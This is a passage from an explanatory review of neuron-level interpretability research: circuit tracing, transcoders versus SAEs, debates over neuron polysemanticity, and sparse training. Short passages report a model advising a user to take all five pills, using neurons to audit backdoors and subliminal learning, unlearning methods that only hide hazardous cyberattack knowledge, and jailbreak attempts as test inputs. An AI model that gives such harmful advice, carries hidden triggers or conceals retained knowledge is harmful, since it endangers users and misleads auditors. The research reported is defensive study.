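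One neuron in the "say a capital" group, neuron 8079 in layer 23, mattered across the set of 50 such questions. It acts through negative activations, and multiplying its activation alone by a factor between 0 and 2 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is better evidence than the tests of whole groups, because the factors were moderate and the effect recurred across questions.

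People who knew Anthropic's groups chose 23 of the 257 neurons, which makes the match with those groups less striking. Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in every circuit at many positions. These neurons may have little to do with Texas, but the model could still depend on them.

The same approach found neurons for addition. Neuron 10677 in layer 21 contributes to the answer almost only when the sum ends in 1, yet its description is about the word "and" before lists. Arora and colleagues found it by sorting problems by the last digit of the answer and looking for neurons whose attribution varied with that digit. A program could do the sorting, but someone had to suggest using the last digit.

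Attribution at least agrees with other evidence about which neurons matter for addition. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports that gradient-based attribution finds addition neurons in layer 18 that another group had already identified.

### Neurons, SAE features and transcoders

SAE and transcoder features have to be learned, so researchers who build circuits from them must repeat the training for every layer and each new version of the model. The circuit often also needs an "error node" to represent whatever the features miss. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely damaged a small model's performance on subject-verb agreement, so the features had missed something important to the task. Training can also split one feature into several narrower ones, such as separate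 features for capitals in different regions, which makes the number of nodes in a circuit depend partly on the size of the SAE.

There is also good evidence for learned features. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. This looks like the opposite of the result for Llama. The difference may be due to using the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs as the baseline, which Arora and colleagues criticise as unfair. Pythia-70M is also a tiny model, so each neuron may have to serve more functions.

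The best case for transcoders comes from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder feature has one vector e for reading and one vector d for writing, so the direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j is

activation of i × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation depends on the text but the dot product doesn't, so one can read the general connection between two features from the weights and use a particular prompt only to see how strong that connection is there. SAE features don't allow this, because the path from one to another may run through thousands of neurons with their own nonlinearities.

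Dunefsky and colleagues used these connections to work out what a feature in GPT-2 small does without looking at any text that activates it. Its inputs came from features for semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets, so they predicted, correctly, that it would fire on semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". This is a demanding test because they had to predict the feature's behaviour from the circuit before checking it.

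They also compared transcoder features with neurons on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 37. When they kept fewer than 24 units in the most important MLP layer, transcoder features preserved more of the model's performance than neurons did. But adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, and the transcoder never fully matched the original layer.

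Fixed connections are a weaker reason to prefer transcoders over neurons than over SAE features. Two simple neurons also have a fixed connection, the dot product of one's output vector with the other's input vector. A gated neuron has two such connections, one to each of its inputs, but it multiplies those inputs, so their combined effect depends on the text. The main advantages of transcoders over neurons are therefore simpler connections and, if training succeeds, clearer meanings.

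Transcoders seem to provide better learned units than SAEs for tracing circuits. *DifFRACT* (2026) found that they matched or modestly beat SAEs in an image generator. *Sparse Transformer* used a model whose true neuron vectors are known by construction, and found that transcoders recovered those vectors more accurately than SAEs did.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are essentially copies of neurons. They compared the reading and writing vectors of every feature in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with those of the neurons. In the later layers, features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for around half of all feature activations, and in some models for most of them.

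They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two transcoders with a million features each had only about 22,000 features in common, and roughly half of those matched neurons. In smaller transcoders, a larger share of the common features matched neurons. A feature that disappears on retraining is a poor candidate for a real part of the model, so this result favours neurons. But it doesn't prove that the other features are meaningless, because two different sets of units can both describe the same computation usefully.

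Neither kind of unit won on everything:

| Test | Better result |
|---|---|
| Reproducing an MLP layer's output | Transcoders |
| Preserving the model's predictions when only the top units are kept | Neurons, after training a linear correction |
| A unit that really fires on a given two-word phrase | Transcoders (76% of phrases, against almost none for neurons) |
| Clear meaning at the strongest activations | About equal |
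| Clear meaning across the whole range of activations | Transcoders |

Without the linear correction, the pruned neurons reproduced the model badly. Neurons can be used as they are, but a small set of them isn't automatically a good substitute for the layer.

In one example, Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". No neuron in the examined layer stood for red, but three polysemantic neurons fired. Transcoder features that each combined two to four neurons gave a clear "red" unit. Someone reading a neuron circuit would have to notice that combination without help.

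### Grouping and describing the neurons automatically

Arora and colleagues sorted the Texas neurons by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step with a program of the same name. The program first traces circuits with RelP on a set of related prompts. It then gives each neuron an attribution profile, which records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token.

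The usual alternative is to look at the few words before the point where a neuron fires. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, however, the eight preceding tokens explain most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depend increasingly on words further back.

ADAG groups neurons that have similar causes and similar effects. For each pair of neurons, it calculates one similarity for causes and another for effects, sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. For example, if two neurons respond to the same words (a similarity of 0.9) but have mostly different effects (0.1), the harmonic mean is 0.18, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. If their effects are opposed, the result is zero. ADAG averages these results over the prompts where both neurons appear, then forms the groups with a standard clustering method.

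A circuit often contains neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, and the grouping should separate them. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposed effects, compared with 14% to 20% for simpler clustering methods. The groups aren't sharply separated, though. They scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means tight and distinct groups. The researchers also have to choose the number of groups.

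For each group, language models write one description of its causes and another of its effects. As with single neurons, a simulator scores several candidates for each description, but it predicts the numbers in the profile instead of activations. On eight groups formed by hand, the best of 20 automatic descriptions scored about the same as an expert's for causes (0.77 against 0.78) and better for effects (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison again favored the automatic descriptions, because the best one was chosen using the same score.

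ADAG's intervention test is more informative. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the other groups had little effect when removed alone, including some with labels about other states, such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids".

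The same program found neurons behind a failure that nobody had mapped before. A user complains about ridiculous diet advice, mentions five leftover pills and says there is no time to check, and Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. ADAG traced about 150 variants of this prompt. Removing a group of 13 neurons that responds to "pills" and seems to steer the model towards safe advice raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%. Doubling a group of 23 neurons that responds to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Some of the increase may come from damage to the model, because removing the first group also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

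ADAG traced 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four GPUs, so computing power is no longer the main obstacle to this kind of analysis. People still chose the prompts and decided which of the resulting groups were worth interpreting.

### One prompt or many

A circuit traced on one prompt leaves out every neuron that was inactive on that prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues describe, for example, a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one text. The trace doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether a Polish surname would fail to activate it in another sentence.

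Tracing more prompts helps only if they differ in ways that separate the possible explanations of a circuit. In the template "The secretaries near the cars", the subject is always the first noun, so a circuit that finds the subject would score the same on every training and test pair as one that finds the first noun. Telling them apart requires a sentence such as "Near the cars, the secretary", where the subject is the second noun.

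*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that neurons that affect a model's answers, even on new questions, may not carry information about those answers. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero weakened the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also affected the model's preference on ten new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that the signal contained information about any particular answer, such as Paris.

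Yavuz then used questions with an intermediate step, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. For each question, Yavuz set 12 neurons to the activations they had when the model was asked only for the first step. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the intermediate answer, "Simba" in this example, then ranked above the right one. Changing random neurons in the same way never had this effect.

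A few of the 12 neurons were often enough to switch the answer. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group, and the smallest that worked had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer. So although the intervention worked, "these 12 neurons produce the answer" is too strong a conclusion. The groups kept their effect when the question was reworded, but had much less effect on questions about other subjects.

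ADAG's "capital city first token" group is a better candidate for a reusable part of the model. Removing it changed the top answer from "Austin" to "Texas" on the Dallas question, and from "Sacramento" to "California" on a question about a Californian city. But both questions use the same wording, so it is unclear whether the group does the same job when a capital comes up in an ordinary paragraph.

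## Are neurons more readable than researchers concluded in 2023?

A circuit, which is a list of neurons, explains a model's answer only if someone can say what each neuron does. In 2023 this looked hopeless for most neurons. In Bricken and colleagues' study, the rater could not form a hypothesis about what the median neuron of a small language model did. In OpenAI's project to describe GPT-2's neurons, about 1.7% of them counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

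Nick Cammarata, who started that project, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that earlier work, including his own, had misread the main examples of unreadable neurons. He thinks researchers can study most neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). But the essay makes claims about specific neurons, and in November two groups published measurements relevant to those claims.

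### The cat and the car

The most famous polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which fires on cat faces and on the fronts of cars. For years, researchers thought the network had put these two unrelated things in one neuron because they seldom appear together, as superposition predicts.

Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. According to a Chinese report, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* by 高 (2026), it also fires on pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it.

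On this account, the mistake came from feature visualisation, in which an optimiser searches for any pixels that raise a neuron's activation. InceptionV1 was trained on many images of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur raise the activation a little and appear in the picture, and a person who sees whiskers concludes that the neuron detects animals. Cammarata's group made the optimiser stay closer to the activations that real photographs cause. They also looked at what lowers the neuron's activation, because it is harder to invent an explanation that fits both what raises it and what lowers it.

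This is a plausible rereading, but a list of V-shaped things that activate the neuron doesn't show how many V-shaped things don't. "V shape" is also a broad category, because most photographs contain one somewhere. A stricter test would run the network on images of open scissors, shirt collars and flying geese, and count how often the neuron fires.

### The car among the dogs

The other rereading matters more for the theory. In *Zoom In*, the car detector built from windows, bodies and wheels passed its signal to neurons in the next layer that mostly seemed to detect dogs. *Zoom In* interpreted this as the network storing the car signal across those neurons, so that later neurons could recover "car" from the combination even though no single dog neuron stood for it.

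Cammarata now says that no part of the network uses that combination. He says his group had AI agents trace gradients through the circuit and ablate parts of it. They concluded that the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and have symmetrical sides. The training photographs contain far more dogs than cars, so images optimised to activate these neurons drifted towards dogs. A car seen from the front activates them for the same reason a dog does, and the signal then continues to the neurons that classify cars and those that classify dogs.

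Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind, and he knows of no other in print. If he is right, the best example of superposition in image models is no longer valid. This doesn't affect the evidence from other models. Toy networks store five features in two numbers, and Bricken and colleagues found features, such as one for Hebrew text, that had no matching neuron.

### InceptionV1 with a better architecture

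Cammarata agrees that the late layers of InceptionV1 are messy, and they come out messy again when he retrains the original design. He thinks this is because the architecture made those layers overflow. He reports that with ordinary modern improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a smaller network should mix more unrelated things in each neuron because it has fewer neurons. Instead, the smaller networks had coarser neurons. For example, a smaller network would have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds.

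Earlier measurements suggest the opposite. In Zimmermann and colleagues' automated comparison, InceptionV1 had the most readable units, and more accurate models tended to have less readable ones. Their test may explain part of the conflict, since it measures whether the images that activate a unit look alike. A neuron that detects V shapes might respond to both a fox's face and a jet of flame, which don't look alike, so it would score badly even if its meaning were clear. Cammarata's criterion has the opposite weakness, because a judge who expects neurons to make sense may be too quick to conclude that they do.

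### How a neuron might pick up its meanings

Instead of superposition, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by responding to one thing, extends during training to neighbouring things, and then extends to their neighbours. One language-model neuron fired on "iy", then on "diy", and eventually on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高 illustrates the idea with a neuron for rapeseed flowers that spreads to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli.

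Superposition and recursive generalization both allow for a neuron that fires on rapeseed and broccoli. If the cause is superposition, the pairing is arbitrary and there need not be any intermediate cases. Recursive generalization predicts that the neuron also fires on cases between the two, and a record of its training should show it starting to fire on them in order. The record matters because a determined person can connect almost any two things in four steps after the fact.

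Even if the theory is right, a neuron with a coherent history can be hard to predict. Someone who knows only that a neuron detects "iy" would not expect it to fire on "do it yourself". The description has to include the whole path and gets longer with every branch.

### Ninety per cent of what?

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" mainly do one thing, though many of these also have minor related functions. About 7% do two related things, and he doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%.

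A gated neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. A neuron that does one thing when its activation is positive and something unrelated when it is negative therefore counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have two clean poles.

The figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata mentions a Trump neuron that activates more weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and a Titanic neuron that activates more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. He says that including weaker activations adds related meanings more often than arbitrary ones. In samples he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small.

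Interpretability tools can also make a neuron seem less readable than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because it often fired just before the word "boat", and the program evaluated it using only the preceding text.

Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, but he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it. The change from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress along one scale, because the model, the tools, the unit of counting and the standard all changed. Rating GPT-2's neurons with the new tools would be a fairer comparison.

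### Silencing nine tenths of the neurons

Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, tried to strengthen the evidence for the claim using another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary MLP layer computes all its neurons for every token. A mixture-of-experts layer divides most of its neurons into small groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. This model also has a shared expert that runs on every token. It uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for any one token.

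For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neuron activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. A rise from 2 to about 2.06, for example, would mean that the model typically gave the correct token about 6% less probability.

That is a small increase for silencing more than nine tenths of the neurons, although a small average rise can hide serious damage on a few difficult tokens. An activation's strength is also an imperfect guide to its importance. Tigges and colleagues report restoring reasoning with usually weak activations, those whose gate and up inputs are both negative.

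They found that a neuron exerts most of its influence when its activation is above its own 97th percentile or below its 3rd. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found that the highest activations account for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. These findings could both be true, because "highest" can refer to very different numbers of activations. Over ten million tokens, the top 3% of a neuron's activations make up 300,000 cases, so someone who inspects the top 20 sees one in 15,000 of them. A neuron could therefore have most of its effect in the top 3% and almost none of it in the examples that people usually look at.

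Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the model caused a neuron to fire and which later parts used its output. They then grouped firings with similar causes and uses into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for instance, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

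Counting a neuron's modes is a better way to count its jobs than judging whether the texts that activate it look alike, because two texts with nothing obvious in common may activate it through the same route and for the same purpose. The count still depends on how similar two routes must be to belong to the same mode.

AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions, which passed three tests:

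- A judge model used the description to tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text, with 95% accuracy. Random text is easy to reject, and if the neuron rarely fires, most of the passages flagged in ordinary use could still be wrong.
- A simulator predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these predictions undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that it was possible to undo. If ablation did 10 units of damage and at most 8 were recoverable, this would be about 5.8 units.
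- A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most informative of these because it measures how much the description's errors worsen the model's performance. OpenAI proposed a similar score in 2023. The result with written texts is impressive, but a description could pass that test while covering only a tenth of what activates the neuron.

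### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap instead studied what a neuron's output vector contributes. They read the vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced earlier in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

The older method, VocabProj, ignores what later layers do to an output vector, while the J-lens includes their average effect. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the residual stream changes the final stream, at the same position and at later ones. It averages the result over many positions in a thousand texts:

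J = average of ∂(final stream) / ∂(stream at this layer)

Multiplying an output vector w by the matrix J gives w's average effect on the final stream. Comparing that effect with the token vectors gives a list of words.

Suppose the stream has two numbers, the vector for "the" is (1, 0), and the vector for "John" is (0, 1). A neuron's output vector w is (1, 0), so VocabProj shows the neuron promoting "the". But the later layers shrink any change in the first number to 0.2 of its size and add 0.9 of the original change to the second number. Jw is therefore (0.2, 0.9), and the J-lens correctly shows the neuron promoting "John".

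The averaging is meant to separate a vector's general effect on what the model is likely to output from its effect in a single text.

Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron contributes the word "John" both in texts about password cracking and in texts about the Gospels. Anyone who looked only at those texts would call the neuron polysemantic, and the automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention John. To judge neurons by their output, Shone and Dunlap counted how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

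However, the J-lens expresses everything in single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also found that the lens doesn't capture most of the features a model represents. If a neuron added "John" together with a signal that has no word, the lens would show only "John". The 1% figure therefore covers only concepts that the lens can express.

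Its readings are also averages, and their quality varies. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the gradients from some text positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts the activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each and mostly discards the bad clusters.

A direction may not have a single meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. A neuron's activation also varies in strength, so its output vector could have different effects at different activations. The J-lens could miss this because it measures only small changes. But Hewitt searched for a vector with this behaviour, so the result doesn't show that neurons normally have such vectors.

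Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes circuits easier to trace, since a reader would otherwise have to translate between the way layer 10 represents "John" and the way layer 20 does.

### Facts spread over many neurons

Dai and colleagues' work on knowledge neurons suggested that a few neurons might store a fact. But in the models Shone and Dunlap studied, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

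Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it, so neuron-level explanations of facts may still be possible. If the neurons individually meant nothing, one could only explain a fact by describing the whole pattern across hundreds of them. Shone and Dunlap also found that the model recalls a fact through several paths. For "Austin is the capital of Texas", one path might narrow the answer to capital cities and another to places in Texas. Ablating a neuron on one path leaves the other intact, so the model still says "Austin".

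An explanation of such a fact is long but readable. It has to include more than the most important neuron, and removing the fact requires finding all the paths.

### Using neurons to detect, steer and audit

If neurons are readable, people should be able to choose useful ones by reading about them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried this on open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the texts that most strongly activate them, their automatic descriptions and their J-lens readings, without further training.

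The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors, when added to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour, worked about as well as trained steering vectors. Training a classifier is therefore probably still the better choice when labelled examples are available, but neurons are more attractive when there are none.

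An auditor also used neurons to find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after that training. Their test cases included backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger, and "subliminal learning", in which a model acquires a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They found that further training reuses functions that neurons already had, so the old descriptions still apply and the comparison is easier.

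In their other case study, they tested methods for "unlearning", which means training a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A method can lower a model's score on a test of hazardous facts while the neurons behind those facts still work.

These results are good evidence that people can learn something useful from descriptions of neurons. They are weaker evidence about how polysemantic neurons are, because an auditor who picks a few helpful neurons from hundreds of thousands doesn't need the rest to be readable.

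### Larger models need more neurons at once

The 92.2% figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the pruning on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons must keep their activations on each token to prevent the loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

The share falls as models grow. In the Gemma 3 family it goes from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same happened in all four families of ordinary, or "dense", models:

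| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person can't read 286,000 neurons to explain one token. Some of the rise may come from setting the limit as a percentage of the loss. A larger model starts with a lower loss, so a 2.9% limit allows it a smaller absolute increase, and its advantage over a small model may lie in those last few hundredths. But this seems very unlikely to explain the whole twentyfold rise.

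The number is also an answer to a different question from Cammarata's, since all 286,000 neurons could each have one clear job. A particular behaviour may also need far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues' circuit for verb agreement needed on the order of a hundred.

inneratom-ai's criticism of the measurement in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is more direct. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. Including it in the count, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the requirement down to 12%, which is still sparse, but less so.

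Mixture-of-experts models can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly program code to an expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in code. inneratom-ai tested this in two such models by sorting the tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The same may not hold in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

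### Were the texts too ordinary?

People mainly want explanations for the cases where a model does something unexpected. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) therefore argues that the choice of test texts is crucial, and suggests harder ones, including gibberish, rare tokens that cause strange behaviour, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

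A neuron that reliably means "Colorado" in news articles might do something else in a string of nonsense. testingthewaters also proposes that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does. This standard is surprisingly hard to meet for many ordinary texts, such as "The capital of Texas is", because anyone can predict the answer from the prompt alone.

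### Better directions than neurons

Even if neurons are readable, the alternatives might explain a network better. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an image classifier even older than InceptionV1. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. The components gave more complete explanations than neurons did on two measures of completeness, and more interpretable ones in a user study.

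Principal components have a natural advantage in completeness. If two neurons always have equal activations, one component captures both, while either neuron alone captures half of the variation. The user study is harder to dismiss, because principal components aren't defined in a way that makes them easy for people to understand. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is an old architecture and that newer ones have more readable neurons.

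The success of principal components doesn't depend on superposition, because there can't be more of them than dimensions and they are all at right angles. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition, if a network's features lie along perpendicular directions that don't match the neurons' axes. Refuting superposition would therefore not be enough to show that neurons are readable.

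### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Both sides may be partly right. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a well-trained transformer working near its full capacity compresses features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. She gives four reasons.

The residual stream needs compression more than the neurons do, because every layer writes to it (all 36 in Qwen3-8B, for example), while each layer's neurons only have to handle that layer's own computation.

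Superposition everywhere would also cause too much interference. Two random directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 other features are present at strength 1, their overlaps add up to noise of about 10/64, or 0.16, in the reading of any one feature. A neuron that handles one feature can filter out noise this small by firing only above a threshold of, say, 0.5. But if every layer passed on fresh noise of this size, 36 layers would accumulate about 0.94, nearly as strong as the feature's own signal of 1. Linsefors thinks that correcting these errors with extra computation is probably not worthwhile.

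Linsefors's remaining reason comes from parameter decomposition, which takes apart a network's weights instead of its activations. It writes a layer's weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them to process any given input. A piece is "alive" if the network needs it for some inputs. She notes that VPD, a method of this kind from Goodfire, found fewer live pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the neurons carried out many more separate computations than their number, one would expect more live pieces than neurons.

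The count is suggestive, but a method designed to find simple decompositions might merge separate computations. Even an accurate count wouldn't show that each piece matches a neuron.

Linsefors also has to explain how a model can know more facts than it has neurons. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that it could use a combination of neurons to recall each fact. For example, there are 161,700 ways to choose three neurons from 100. The model can't store an unrelated fact in every combination, because changing one neuron's weights affects all the combinations that include it. But it wouldn't need a separate neuron for each fact, and each neuron could still have a meaning such as "in Texas".

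Researchers at Anthropic disagree about the neurons. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still assumed that each neuron contributes to several features in a way that depends on context. It agrees with Linsefors about the residual stream, where it found connections that can only make predictions worse.

### What counts as one job

Much of the dispute comes from people counting different things:

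| Source | Model | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One block, 512 neurons | A rater's score across the whole range of activation | Median of 0 out of 14 |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 XL | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | About 1.7% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Groups of strong firings with similar causes and uses | One dominant group in most neurons |
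| Shone and Dunlap | Open models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Cases of adding two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

Judgments about whether a neuron is polysemantic can differ without contradicting each other, because they use different criteria. The "John" neuron would count as polysemantic if its texts were sorted by topic, but as having one job if it were judged by its output. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to steam engines may or may not count as polysemantic, depending on how strong a response has to be to count.

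Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. His estimate is also compatible with Cammarata's 90% figure, because someone could know what every neuron in a model responds to without knowing how 286,000 of them combine to produce a token.

Two disagreements remain. The first is whether the things that share a neuron are related or arbitrary, which determines whether a few examples of the neuron firing indicate what else it fires on. The second is whether the weak activations that these studies ignore matter on hard or unusual inputs. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% claim by labelling neurons. The result would be most informative if some of the texts were unusual and if the raters also judged SAE features and random directions without knowing which were which. Bricken and colleagues' rater judged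 neurons and features blind in this way.

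## Can a network be trained so that its neurons are readable?

The methods described so far start from a finished network, but researchers can also change the training to make the network easier to read. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests that design matters, since ordinary modern improvements made nearly all its last-layer neurons readable. Other groups have changed the design specifically to get readable neurons, and have had to find out how much capability the network loses or how much more computing power it needs.

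### An activation function that favours single neurons

The usual activation functions act on each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of the neurons' inputs, and softmax turns it into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest input getting the largest share. If four neurons have inputs (2, 0, 0, 0), the first gets a share of 0.71 and the output is about (1.42, 0, 0, 0). The inputs (1, 1, 1, 1) form a vector of the same length, but each neuron gets a share of 0.25, so the output is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which has a length of 0.5. Training therefore favors giving features their own neurons, because a feature keeps most of its strength on one neuron but only a quarter of it when spread over four.

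This seemed to make neurons much more readable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after the activation function removed the performance loss, even in a model with 50 billion parameters.

Raters then judged 600 neurons without knowing which kind of model each came from. They had a minute or two per neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule covered at least 80% of its strongest firings. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers.

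The normalisation step may have restored performance partly by letting the model use features spread across many neurons again. It rescales the layer's whole output, so it can enlarge a feature that the activation function has just shrunk. To check this, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples, not blinded, for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Far more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word after normalisation than before. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the model still relied on many features that were now harder to see.

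They later lost confidence in the rating test too, because it covered only the strongest firings, which the design tends to make easier to interpret. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore good evidence that design affects what neurons do when they fire strongly, but not that the networks as a whole became easier to understand.

### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made a more drastic change in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (ICML 2026), forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. A neuron in an ordinary, or dense, model reads every number in the residual stream, but one in a weight-sparse model can read only a few, so spreading a concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections.

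Their models, most with eight layers, learned to predict Python code. After each training update, the program kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share it kept shrank gradually, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. The program also set about three quarters of the activations to zero.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because this determines whether ".add" or "+=" follows its name. For each task, they used an optimiser to search for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels (single numbers in an attention head's vectors), and the places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its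 edges are the nonzero weights between these nodes. They fixed every node outside the circuit at its average activation. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.

At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating a circuit alone severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed versions of both the faithfulness and completeness tests.

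### A circuit small enough to draw

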